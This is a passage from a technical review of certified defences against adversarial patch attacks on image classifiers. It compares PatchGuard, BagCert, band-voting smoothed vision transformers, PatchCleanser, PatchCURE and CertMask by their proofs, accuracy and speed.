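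These numbers were a clear advance at the time over the first certified defence against patches, in which Chiang and colleagues tracked the range of values that each intermediate result in an ordinary network could take. That defence certified about 30% of CIFAR-10 images, with a clean accuracy of only 47.8%, and required too much computation to run on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, PatchGuard certified fewer than half of the images it classified correctly. Its clean accuracy was 54.6%, far below the 76.1% of an undefended ResNet-50 but close to BagNet-17's 56.5%, so most of the loss in clean accuracy came from the small receptive fields and not from the masking. *PatchCleanser* (2021) concludes that this dependence on particular architectures greatly limited the early defences.

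The number of classes explains part of the gap between datasets. On ImageNet, a certificate fails if even one of the 999 other classes can score too close to the correct one, and many of those classes are similar breeds or objects. With only two classes, cats and dogs, PatchGuard certified 91.4% of images against a 2% patch. On ImageNet, it certified 52.9% when the correct class only had to stay among the top five. An image meets that weaker guarantee if no more than four other classes have a highest possible score above the correct class's lowest.

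### Choosing the receptive field and the threshold

On ImageNette, the 17-pixel receptive field gave the best certified accuracy against a 2% patch, just ahead of 33 pixels, with 9 pixels last. The order was different on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, where it also changed with the size of the patch:

| Receptive field | 0.4% patch | 2.4% patch | 6.2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 61.0% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
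| 17 pixels | 63.8% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| 9 pixels | 62.4% | 51.7% | 37.5% |

Smaller receptive fields helped more as the patch grew, although clean accuracy with the 9-pixel field was only about 75%. A defender worried about large patches may therefore prefer a network with a smaller receptive field, even if it is less accurate.

The threshold $T$ lets the defence leave most clean images unchanged. At $T=0.4$, it flagged a window on only 0.7% of clean ImageNette images. But an attacker can keep the affected window's share of the evidence just below the threshold, so the bound for rivals grows to $t/(1-T)$.

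| Threshold | A rival's bound, as a multiple of $t$ | Certified, ImageNette | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 86.7% | 47.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 79.9% | 14.8% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 68.0% | 14.3% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 38.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.2% | 0% |
| 1 | No limit | 0% | 0% |

In the banana example, a threshold of 0.5 would allow "toaster" to reach 800 points, more than the 700 that "banana" is guaranteed to keep. Giving up the certificates gains the defence very little, since raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increased clean accuracy on ImageNette by only half a percentage point.

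A second reason to keep the threshold at zero is that the published certification procedure can overestimate the correct class's lowest score when $T$ is above zero. The procedure first deletes the evidence in the affected window, then checks whether any remaining window exceeds the threshold. With $T=0.2$, "banana" has 820 points left, and its strongest window holds 120 of them, or 15%. This is below the threshold, so the procedure treats the defence as removing nothing and takes 820 as the minimum.

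An attacker could do better by adding evidence for the correct class. If the strongest window overlaps the affected one, adding 60 points of "banana" evidence in the overlap raises the strongest window's share to 180 of 880 points, just over 20%. The defence then removes all 180 and leaves 700. "Banana" still wins here, because "toaster" can reach only 500, but if the scores were closer, the procedure could certify a prediction that a patch can change. Always subtracting the strongest remaining window would fix this. The default threshold already has that effect, so the main results are sound, but the certified accuracies for thresholds between 0 and 1 may be too high.

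### When the attacker breaks the assumptions

If a patch is 33 pixels wide instead of the expected 32, it can affect 49 of BagNet-17's positions. A 6 by 6 mask then leaves at least 13 of them unmasked, and PatchGuard sets no upper limit on the evidence they can hold, so its guarantee no longer holds at all.

Voting tolerates a larger patch better, since each of the 13 extra positions still has only one vote per class. The defender can also use the same votes to recompute the certificate for a larger patch. In the example with 300 and 235 votes, the lead outside every 7 by 7 window would have to exceed 49.

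The CIFAR-10 results for PatchGuard with BagNet depend on the assumption that the attacker edits the enlarged image rather than the original. Otherwise, the 6 by 6 window used for those results is too small.

Overestimating the patch size does much less harm. With a mask large enough for a 3% patch, PatchGuard certified 87.1% of ImageNette images against a 1% patch, compared with 89.0% for a mask of exactly the right size. Xiang and colleagues needed a tighter proof to show this. It takes into account that a mask larger than the affected window also removes some of the surrounding clean evidence for the rival class, which lowers that class's bound. Oversized masks did more harm on CIFAR-10, where a mask for a 6.2% patch reduced certified accuracy against a 0.4% patch from 63.8% to 52.8%.

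The defender also has to know the patch's shape. Xiang and colleagues tested rectangles covering between 4% and 5% of the image, from 16 by 144 to 144 by 16 pixels, and certified 78% to 81% of ImageNette images, but they used a mask sized to match each shape. A 16 by 144 strip needs a mask of 4 by 20 positions, and the 8 by 8 mask that suits a 48-pixel square would leave most of the strip's effects in place.

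Two patches defeat PatchGuard's standard mask because the attacker can place strong evidence for the same rival in two distant windows, and the defence removes only one of them. One remedy is a single mask that covers both patches, but it may have to cover most of the image. Another is to remove a fixed number of individual positions with the most evidence, wherever they are. This keeps the bound on rivals' evidence, but the correct class can lose more evidence than it would from masking a single window, so fewer images get a certificate.

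The same clipping and voting rules apply to several patches, because only the total number of affected positions matters. The required margin grows with that number. Two 32-pixel patches can affect 72 positions, so the simple voting test would require a lead of more than 144 votes. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence for networks that locate objects, combines BagNet with clipping and notes that PatchGuard's masking has only limited robustness to multiple patches.

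### What a certificate leaves open

PatchGuard's 26.0% on ImageNet is a lower bound on its accuracy against one square patch covering up to 2% of the pixels. Such a guarantee also requires the certification procedure to be implemented correctly, as Xiang and colleagues state in *PATCHCURE*.

To see how far the true accuracy might be above such a bound, Metzen and Yatsura attacked BagCert at the location and with the rival class that looked weakest in their location-aware test. The patches usually flipped the votes in the inner part of the affected area but were much less successful near its border, where a patch covers only the edge of each receptive field. The certificate assumes that every affected vote flips, so it overestimates what these patches achieved. A stronger attack might narrow that gap.

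*PatchCensor* (2021) notes that recovering the right answer can be impossible when a patch hides the critical region. A better proof therefore can't certify every image, because a patch may cover the object itself. In a test on ImageNette, PatchGuard had a certified accuracy of 50.7% against a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, about 18% of the image. A patch of 192 by 192 pixels can affect every position in BagNet-17, and the defence then does no better than random guessing.

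Published certificates also usually start from a clean image with a known label, while a classifier in use may receive an image that already contains a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *MRCert* when a certificate for the received image also protects the answer on the clean original. The clean and patched versions differ only inside one patch-sized area, so a single patch can turn either into the other. If no single patch can change the defence's answer on the received image, the answer on the clean original must be the same. This assumes that every input is either clean or contains one patch within the size limit.

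Certifying the received image requires a larger margin than keeping the answer correct. In the example with 300 and 235 votes, the worst attack leaves "banana" ahead by 4 votes, so the answer is still right, but the lead is far too small to certify the received image. Under the simple test, a clean lead of more than 144 votes would be enough, because an attack could reduce it by at most 72 and the remaining lead would still exceed 72.

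Even then, the certificate shows only that the patch didn't change the answer. A newly received image has no known label to check the answer against, so if the classifier mistakes a clean photograph of a banana for a toaster by a wide enough margin, it can certify "toaster".

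## Limiting what each part of a transformer can see

Clipped BagNet, BagCert and PatchGuard all start from a convolutional network with kernels so small that a patch cannot affect most features. In a vision transformer, a patch can change every token after the first layer. A defender can limit this spread by running the network separately on many narrow bands of the image and counting the predictions as votes. Another way is to restrict attention so that tokens in one part of the image receive no information from the other parts.

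### Voting over narrow bands

The first method was originally developed for convolutional networks. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, trained a network to classify an image from a single vertical band, with all other pixels replaced by a special "null" value. To classify a new image, they run the network on the band at every horizontal position, one pixel apart. A band that runs past the right edge continues at the left edge, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 bands. As in BagCert, each band gives one vote to every class whose score exceeds a threshold, and the class with the most votes is the answer.

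Each run corresponds to one local feature in BagNet, with the band as its receptive field. Pixels outside the band never enter the network, so it doesn't matter how far information travels inside it.

By the earlier counting formula, a patch $m$ pixels wide overlaps $m+b-1$ bands of width $b$. With 19-pixel bands and a 32-pixel patch, that gives

$$32+19-1=50$$

of the 224 bands, or 22%. Because the bands wrap around, the number is exactly 50 wherever the patch lies. Under the simple voting condition, the correct class therefore has to lead by more than 100. If each band casts one vote and a single rival gets all the votes that the correct class doesn't, the correct class needs 163 of the 224. If the other votes are scattered, 120 are enough as long as no rival has more than 19.

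The method is called "derandomized" because it replaced one in which Levine and Feizi showed the network small random sets of pixels. There were too many possible sets to try them all, so they had to estimate the vote. With bands, they can count it exactly. On CIFAR-10, they certified 57.4% of images with the exact count, compared with 50.4% when they sampled the bands at random.

Keeping the visible pixels together also lets the patch affect fewer votes. In an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, four pixels chosen at random include at least one attacked pixel 46% of the time. A 2 by 2 block shows four pixels too, but only 25% of its possible positions overlap the patch.

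On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's final classifier had 83.8% clean accuracy and certified 57.6% of images against a 5-by-5-pixel patch, nearly twice as many as the first certified defence, by Chiang and colleagues. On ImageNet, with 25-pixel bands and a patch covering about 2% of the image, it had 44.6% clean accuracy and certified 13.9% of images. It had to run the network once for each column of pixels in the image.

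### Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept the bands and the vote but used a vision transformer to classify each band. They add position vectors to all the tokens, to record where each belongs in the image, before discarding every token whose square lies entirely outside the band. A 19-pixel band touches two columns of the token grid at most positions and three at the rest, so only 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens remain.

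They compared transformers with convolutional networks of similar or larger size, using 19-pixel bands and a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy without voting | Clean accuracy with voting | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 79.9% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
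| ViT-B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |

ViT-S's certified accuracy was 13 percentage points higher than ResNet-50's, and it ran over ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10 the gap in accuracy was about 5 points. Without voting, ResNet-50 processes the same 1,024 images in 0.67 seconds and ViT-B in 0.95 seconds, so voting made ResNet-50 about 220 times slower and ViT-B 33 times slower.

Salman and colleagues give two reasons why transformers handle mostly blank images better than convolutional networks do. A transformer can leave out the blank tokens, while a convolutional network has to process the blank pixels too. Self-attention also lets all the visible tokens exchange information from the first layer, while a convolutional network combines information over wider areas gradually, layer by layer.

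The first reason explains the speed but not the accuracy, because the transformers were about as accurate on the bands when they also processed the blank tokens. The second reason is a more plausible explanation for the accuracy. After ResNet-50's first stage, each feature has a receptive field 35 pixels wide, which is wider than the band. From then on, every feature mixes image content with blank space using fixed weights, whereas attention can give the blank tokens little weight.

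The global attention that makes an ordinary transformer easy to fool is useful here. The patch may well capture all the attention in a band that overlaps it, but that band's vote is already counted as lost in the proof.

### How much of the advantage comes from the architecture

Part of the gap between ViT-S and ResNet-50 came from the width of the bands. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on 37-pixel bands, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%, and its gap with ViT-S narrowed from 13 points to 6.

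A convolutional network can certify more images than a vision transformer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, compared ViT-B with ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network with almost the same number of weights. With 37-pixel bands, ResNeXt-101 certified 36.7% of ImageNet images and an ordinary ViT-B certified 31.9%. But Salman and colleagues certified 38.2% with ViT-B and bands of the same width, so differences in training changed the result more than the choice between these two architectures did. ViT-B was still faster, taking 137 seconds for 1,024 images, compared with 568 for ResNeXt-101.

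All these results use the simple voting test. The location-aware test from BagCert would also work for bands, because a patch always affects 50 neighbouring ones. It would certify every image that the simple test certifies, and possibly more.

### Choosing the bands

A wider band makes each vote more accurate but lets the patch affect more votes. With 37-pixel bands, a 32-pixel patch touches 68 bands, so the lead has to exceed 136, compared with 100 for 19-pixel bands. The wider bands still left ViT-B's certified accuracy almost unchanged, at 38.2%, and raised its clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2%. On CIFAR-10, where images are only 32 pixels wide, 4-pixel bands worked best and wider ones did much worse.

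Square blocks are an alternative to bands, but Salman and colleagues found that ViT-B's certified accuracy was up to 5 points lower with blocks, even after they searched for the best block size and spacing. This happened although blocks can show the network more of the image for the same exposure to the patch. A block 75 pixels wide shows 11% of a 224-pixel image, compared with 8.5% for a 19-pixel band, and a 32-pixel patch touches 22% of all possible positions in both cases. The amount of visible image is evidently not all that matters. A full-height band may be more likely to cross the object.

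A defender can save most of the computation by using only every $s$-th band. The patch then touches at most $\lceil(m+b-1)/s\rceil$ bands. With 19-pixel bands and a stride of 10, that is 5 of 23. ViT-B took 3.2 seconds for 1,024 images instead of 31.5, and its certified accuracy fell only from 38.3% to 36.9%. It certified exactly the same share against a patch of 23 pixels, because that patch also touches up to 5 bands. (The appendix by Salman and colleagues prints a formula without the band's width, but their results match the one given here.)

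The stride should divide the width of the image. If the bands start every 10 pixels from 0 to 220, the next one after wrapping around starts only 4 pixels later. A patch at the left edge then touches six bands instead of five, and the proof has to allow for the extra band.

### From separate runs to separate groups

A transformer can process several bands in one run, instead of needing a separate run for each, if no token attends to anything outside its own band. ECViT, a defence built by Chen and colleagues, places neighbouring bands side by side in the same run and computes attention separately inside each. With 37-pixel bands, this cuts the number of runs from 224 to 37. The Base version took 40.5 seconds for 1,024 images, compared with 137 seconds for the ordinary ViT-B in the same experiments.

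ECViT-B also had higher clean and certified accuracy, at 78.6% and 41.7%. Much of that gain came from its training, which has three stages and teaches the network to reconstruct parts of the image it isn't given. The network first gets about 60% of the image and reconstructs the whole, then gets 30% and reconstructs 60%, and finally gets one band and reconstructs 30%. With the same total amount of training, certified accuracy was 38.8% after the first stage alone and 41.7% after all three.

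Restricting attention to a band has the same effect as cutting the band out and running the network on it alone, as long as nothing else connects the bands. ECViT still needs 37 runs because it uses a band at every pixel position, and those bands overlap. If the bands didn't overlap, one run would cover the whole image.

### Attention inside fixed groups

In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues use non-overlapping groups in a version of ViT-B that they call ViT-SRF, for "small receptive field". It works as follows:

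1. Cut the image into 14 by 14 tokens and add position vectors, as in any vision transformer with 16-pixel squares.
2. Divide the tokens into groups of equal size. The groups can be full-height bands two tokens wide (14 by 2), full-height bands one token wide (14 by 1), or squares of four tokens (2 by 2).
3. In each attention layer, let every token attend only to the tokens in its own group. The attention weights within the group add up to 1.
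4. Keep the same groups through all 12 layers.
5. Average the final features over the whole image and apply a linear classifier.

The final average is the first operation that combines the groups. In the complete defence, Xiang and colleagues replace this average with a safer rule. They can also return to global attention after an earlier layer.

The conference slides by Xiang and colleagues show each token in only one group, with no attention between groups. Because the groups don't overlap, the distance from the start of one group to the start of the next equals the group width, and the formula $\lceil(p+r-1)/s\rceil$ gives the following counts of groups that a 32-pixel patch can touch.

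| Group, in tokens | Height and width in pixels | Number of groups | Touched, at most | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 by 2 | 224 by 32 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 14 by 1 | 224 by 16 | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| 2 by 2 | 32 by 32 | 49 | 4 | 8% |

The patch covers parts of at most nine tokens, but attention can spread its influence to every token in the groups that the patch overlaps. That is up to 56 tokens with 14 by 2 groups, 42 with 14 by 1 groups and 16 with 2 by 2 groups. The patch has no effect on the other tokens, even after the twelfth layer.

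Like other band-based defences, full-height groups are weak against wide patches. A strip one pixel tall and as wide as the image touches every group in both band layouts, but only 7 of the 49 groups in the 2 by 2 layout.

### What smaller groups cost

Xiang and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet and speed for these transformers and for three BagNets, all with plain averaging:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Images per second |
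|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, global attention | 83.7% | 191.7 |
| ViT-SRF, 14 by 2 | 79.4% | 195.2 |
| ViT-SRF, 14 by 1 | 77.4% | 190.4 |
| ViT-SRF, 2 by 2 | 72.7% | 166.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 295.5 |
| BagNet-45 | 74.7% | 184.5 |
| BagNet-33 | 73.0% | 192.2 |
| BagNet-17 | 67.3% | 192.0 |

With plain averaging, none of these networks has any certified accuracy yet.

Clean accuracy drops by 4 points with the widest groups and by 11 with the smallest. Speed hardly changes for the two band layouts. Dividing the tokens into 2 by 2 groups cuts the number of attention weights between image tokens from 38,416 to 784 per head, but attention is only a small part of the computation in ViT-B at this image size. Most of the rest is processing each token separately.

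Small groups even add some computation, because each group needs its own class token. This raises the total from 197 tokens to 203, 210 or 245, depending on the layout. The reported number of operations per image rises accordingly, from 17.6 billion for ViT-B to 21.1 billion with 2 by 2 groups. Rearranging the tokens into groups also takes time.

The 2 by 2 layout is almost directly comparable to BagNet-33, since its regions are 32 pixels wide and BagNet-33's are 33. It has a clean accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 73.0% for BagNet-33, which is also somewhat faster. So at this size, attention inside the region was no better than convolution. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the transformers started from weights pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, while the BagNets were trained from scratch.

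The BagNets in this table also benefited from a newer training recipe, which raised BagNet-33's accuracy from 66.7% to 73.0%. The same recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 80.1%, so BagNet-33's deficit shrank only from about 9 points to 7.

The transformer has the advantage when the regions are larger. A 14 by 1 group covers 7% of the image, and a region of BagNet-45 covers 4%. If BagNet-45 has the same stride of 8 as the other BagNets, a 32-pixel patch can affect up to 100 of its 529 features, or 19%, close to the 21% for 14 by 1 groups. At that similar exposure, the transformer is nearly 3 percentage points more accurate. With 14 by 2 groups, its accuracy is within a point of ResNet-50's, although no token receives information from more than a seventh of the image before the final average.

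### Why shifted windows do not confine a patch

Swin also restricts each attention operation to a small group of tokens, but it doesn't offer the same guarantee because its groups change from layer to layer.

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a network designed to handle large images efficiently. It starts with tokens 4 pixels wide and computes attention inside windows of 7 by 7 tokens. In every second layer, the windows shift by three tokens in each direction, so that they straddle the previous boundaries. After each of the first three stages, the network merges every 2 by 2 block of tokens into one, so a window of 7 by 7 tokens then covers four times the area.

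We can follow a 32-pixel patch in the top left corner through Swin-T, the smallest version, which has 12 attention layers:

| Attention layer | Token width | Windows | Reach per side | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 pixels | Regular | 56 pixels | 6% |
| 2 | 4 pixels | Shifted | 68 pixels | 9% |
| 3 | 8 pixels | Regular | 112 pixels | 25% |
| 4 | 8 pixels | Shifted | 136 pixels | 37% |
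| 5 | 16 pixels | Regular | 224 pixels | 100% |

In the first layer, the patch overlaps two windows in each direction, each 28 pixels wide, and can change every token in them. In the second layer, a shifted window contains some of those tokens and three columns of clean ones, which the patch can then change too. By the fifth layer, it can change every token, leaving no clean ones for the remaining seven layers. The same is true for a 32-pixel patch anywhere else in the image.

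The difference from ViT-SRF comes down to repetition. For any set of tokens $S$, let $G(S)$ be all the tokens in the groups that contain at least one member of $S$. If the groups stay the same and don't overlap, applying the rule a second time adds nothing:

$$G(G(S))=G(S).$$

Twelve layers then reach no further than one layer. If the next layer uses a different division $H$, then $H(G(S))$ is usually larger than $G(S)$, and the reach keeps growing as the layers alternate. Liu and colleagues added the shift to connect neighbouring windows in this way, and found that it helped with classifying images, locating objects and labelling pixels.

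Removing the shift from Swin would slow the spread without stopping it. The windows would still grow as the tokens merge, covering 28, 56, 112 and finally 224 pixels per side. The last stage has 7 by 7 tokens, so a single window contains the whole image. Stopping before that stage wouldn't help much, since a patch in the centre of the image touches all four 112-pixel windows.

Swin's fooling rate was close to that of convolutional networks in the matched comparison, so local windows may well weaken a patch in practice. But they leave no final token that a proof could treat as unaffected by the patch.

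The pattern of connections across all the layers determines how far a patch's influence can spread. A network can use attention and still strictly limit that spread, while using convolution doesn't guarantee a limit. ViT-SRF uses attention in every layer, yet a patch leaves most of its tokens unaffected. In ResNet-50, no kernel is more than 7 wide, but every kernel wider than 1 extends the reach of the layers before it, until a patch can change all 49 final features.

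A single extra connection between groups can let a patch influence the whole image. If the groups in ViT-SRF shared one class token instead of having one each, and every token could attend to it, a patch in one group could change the class token in the first layer and, through it, every token in the image in the second.

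## Choosing between local features and masking the image

A certified defense can either confine a patch's influence to a few features or keep the patch's pixels out of the network. PatchGuard and BagCert confine the influence, which takes only about one pass through the network per image but greatly reduces accuracy on clean images.

A masking defence covers part of the image with a blank mask and runs an ordinary global network on the rest. If the mask hides the whole patch, the patch can't influence the prediction, even though every token can use information from every other. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is, so has to try many masks and run the network again for each one.

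### How double masking works

*PatchCleanser* describes a defence of this kind that works with any image classifier. The defence uses a set of square masks, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least $p+s-1$ pixels wide. The default is six mask positions per side, which gives 36 masks. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the masks start up to 33 pixels apart, so each is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide and hides 8% of the image.

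The defence then works in up to three steps:

1. Run the network on the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. Leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 answers now agree, return that answer.
3. If no mask passes step 2, return the most common answer from step 1.

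A clean image usually needs only step 1, because a photograph of a banana still looks like a banana with 8% of the image hidden. Suppose an attacker adds a toaster patch. Most masks leave the patch visible, and the network predicts "toaster". The mask that hides the patch produces the minority prediction, "banana". Adding any second mask to this one still produces "banana", so the defence returns "banana".

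A minority answer can also be wrong, for example when a mask leaves part of the patch visible and the network answers "cat". Step 2 adds second masks to that masked image too. One of them hides the patch and the network answers "banana", so the answers disagree and the defence discards "cat".

### Why agreement under all pairs of masks is a proof

Write $F$ for the network's answer, $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its correct class and $\mathcal M$ for the set of masks. The certificate requires the network to be right under every pair of masks on the clean image:

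$$F(x\odot m\odot m')=y\quad\text{for all } m,m'\in\mathcal M .$$

The two masks in a pair may be the same, so the condition also covers single masks. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, which makes 666 images to check.

Let $x'$ be any attacked version of $x$, and let $m^*$ be a mask that hides the whole patch. The two images differ only under that mask, so $x'\odot m^*=x\odot m^*$. None of the three steps can then return a wrong answer:

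- In step 1, the mask $m^*$ gives $y$. If all the answers agree, they agree on $y$.
- In step 2, whichever mask $m$ is in place, adding $m^*$ gives $F(x'\odot m\odot m^*)=F(x\odot m\odot m^*)=y$. The answers can therefore agree only on $y$.
- In step 3, a wrong answer could win only if it were the most common one in step 1. But then $m^*$ would be among the masks that step 2 tests, and all its second-mask answers would be $y$. The defence would have returned $y$ before reaching step 3.

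The proof makes no assumption about what the network does while any part of the patch is visible. The result holds even if the patch takes all the attention and determines the answer in those runs. It depends on how well the network classifies images with two pieces missing.

Vision transformers classify masked images well, although they were the easiest networks to fool without a defence. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reports 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy with ViT-B, compared with 81.6% and 53.0% with a ResNet, and 79.4% and 53.8% with ResMLP, a network that mixes all positions using fixed weights. The defence lowers each network's clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

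### The price of more masks

Using fewer masks requires fewer runs of the model, but each mask has to be larger to leave no gaps. With two positions per side, the four masks are 128 pixels wide, and a pair of them can hide up to 63% of the image. In tests on 5,000 ImageNet images, ViT-B with four masks took 79 milliseconds per image and certified 44.3%. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds and certified 62.2%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 82.7% with four masks and 83.8% with 36. In the same tests, BagCert took 14 milliseconds per image and PatchGuard took 44 milliseconds.

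These are average times, and an attacked image usually takes longer because it triggers step 2. In the worst case, all 36 masks give different answers, and the defence needs 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 runs unless it reuses results. So an attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to delay it. *PatchCleanser* describes a variant with the same guarantee but somewhat lower clean accuracy, whose worst-case number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks.

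### Moving the masks inside the network

Most of the runs in double masking repeat the same early calculations on nearly the same image. PatchCURE avoids this by splitting the network in two. In the version that Xiang and colleagues built from ViT-B, the layers before the split use attention within fixed groups of tokens, and the layers after it use global attention. The defence runs the local layers once, applies double masking to the features they produce, and reruns only the global layers for each mask.

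The proof is the same as before, with features in place of pixels. The features must be local, because a patch that reached all of them would leave none clean. With full-height groups two tokens wide, a 32-pixel patch touches at most two neighbouring groups out of seven. A mask that hides two neighbouring groups is therefore enough, and it has six possible positions.

Moving the split changes accuracy and speed as follows, for ImageNet and a 2% patch:

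| Local layers, out of 12 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |

With 12 local layers, only the final averaging and the linear classifier have to run repeatedly, and they take almost no compute, so the defence is about as fast as an undefended ViT-B. Making the last six layers global raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy by 3.3, but the defence becomes more than five times slower. Making the first six global as well adds less than half a point to either.

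Certified accuracy hardly improves in this table because the masks stay the same size. Two masks can hide four of the seven groups, or 57% of the features, and many images can't be certified with that much hidden, however good the global part is. Smaller groups allow smaller masks. Two masks hide at most 43% of the features with groups one token wide, and at most 16% with 2 by 2 groups. When all the layers are global, certified accuracy rises from 47.8% to 53.8% to 61.6% across these three layouts, but the number of masks rises from 6 to 12 to 36, and speed falls from 19.7 to 8.3 to 2.0 images per second.

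With 12 local layers, smaller groups help much less because the local features get worse. Certified accuracy is 44.2%, 47.1% and 46.8% for the same three layouts.

PatchCURE's fastest versions improve on PatchGuard by replacing BagNet with a transformer and PatchGuard's own rule with double masking. Xiang and colleagues ran a test that separates the two effects. The original PatchGuard, with BagNet-17, had 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy. Applying its rule to a transformer with groups one token wide gave 75.2% and 29.9%, and using double masking with the same kind of transformer gave 76.3% and 47.1%. The transformer therefore accounts for nearly all the gain in clean accuracy, and double masking for most of the gain in certified accuracy.

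Double masking does better because its certificate removes the same two windows of evidence from every class, while PatchGuard's removes two from the correct class but only one from its rival. If the evidence is never negative and the windows are the same, every image that passes PatchGuard's test also passes the double-masking test, and others may pass too.

### The defences side by side

Xiang and colleagues also compared PatchCURE with earlier defences on ImageNet. In every row, the attacker can place one square patch, covering up to 2% of the pixels, anywhere in the image. Smoothed ViT is the band-voting defence by Salman and colleagues.

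| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, undefended | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCURE, 12 local layers, 14 by 2 groups | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, 12 local layers, 14 by 1 groups | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| Smoothed ViT, faster setting | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |
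| Smoothed ViT, most robust setting | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchCURE, 6 local layers, 14 by 2 groups | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

PatchCleanser's accuracy is slightly lower here than in its own paper because this ViT-B had no extra training images.

The fast versions of PatchCURE beat PatchGuard, BagCert and Smoothed ViT on both clean and certified accuracy, and no defence in the table is faster. Only PatchCleanser certifies clearly more images, but it is slower. Not every PatchCURE setting is worth using. With no local layers and 14 by 1 groups, PatchCURE certifies 53.8% of images at 8.3 images per second, while PatchCleanser's faster setting certifies 55.1% at 12.5 per second, with clean accuracy only half a point lower.

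The speeds, unlike the accuracies, depend on the hardware. Xiang and colleagues timed clean images in batches of four on one workstation graphics card. In another of their tables, PatchGuard and BagCert are about 10% slower than here, so small differences mean little. Large differences can also mislead, since Salman and colleagues' own timing of a Smoothed ViT with narrower bands works out at about 32 images per second, forty times the 0.8 in the table.

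Using a larger network also improves accuracy but takes more time. ViT-L with all 24 layers local reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images per second. These results are close to those of ViT-B with nine local layers, but ViT-L needed more than twice the memory.

### What CertMask, HiCert and MRCert guarantee

Three defences published between November 2025 and October 2026 report results that look comparable with these but don't all guarantee the same thing. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE certify recovery, meaning they return the correct class despite the patch. Detection is easier, since the defence only has to raise an alarm when a patch has changed the answer. But an attacker can force a detection defence to raise an alarm on every image, which may be as harmful as a wrong answer if nobody is there to respond.

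Detecting a patch takes only one round of masking. Minority Reports, a defence from 2020, raises an alarm if any single mask changes the predicted class. If the model classifies the clean image correctly under every mask, a patch can't cause a wrong answer without raising the alarm, because the model still predicts the correct class when a mask covers the patch. With ViT-B and a 2% patch, this check certifies 74.3% of ImageNet images for detection. PatchCURE's 14 by 2 version with 12 local layers certifies 64.7%, at 196.8 images per second.

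CertMask, by Lyu and colleagues, reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy with ViT-B against a patch covering 2% of the image. The certified accuracy would be more than 13 points higher than PatchCleanser's. The defence assumes one rectangular patch of known size. The certified figure is for recovering the correct label and doesn't come from running an attack, but the paper doesn't prove that the defence recovers that label.

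CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that at least six of them hide any possible patch. If the classifier's predictions on the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common prediction. The paper's theorems cover only the placement and number of masks. They don't show that this vote returns the correct class, and it can fail. Suppose the classifier correctly predicts "banana" under the six masks that hide the patch and under one other mask, but predicts "toaster" under all the rest. "Banana" now appears seven times, so the defence returns "toaster". An attacker needs little planning to cause this, because the classifier will often also be correct when a mask hides most of the patch.

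The reported figures also look more like detection results than recovery results. The 75.5% is close to the 74.3% for Minority Reports, a detection defense. In a test with 3% patches, the figure was highest, at 78.6%, when only one mask had to hide each patch, even though a single correct vote is the easiest to overturn. Until someone proves that the vote works, the 75.5% shouldn't be treated as the same kind of result as PatchCleanser's 61.1%.

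CertMask's speed is uncertain too. Lyu and colleagues argue that one round of $n$ masks takes much less computation than the up to $n^2$ runs in double masking, but they report no running times. Their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for a 2% patch at their settings. PatchCleanser needs 36 runs for most clean images and at most 1,296.

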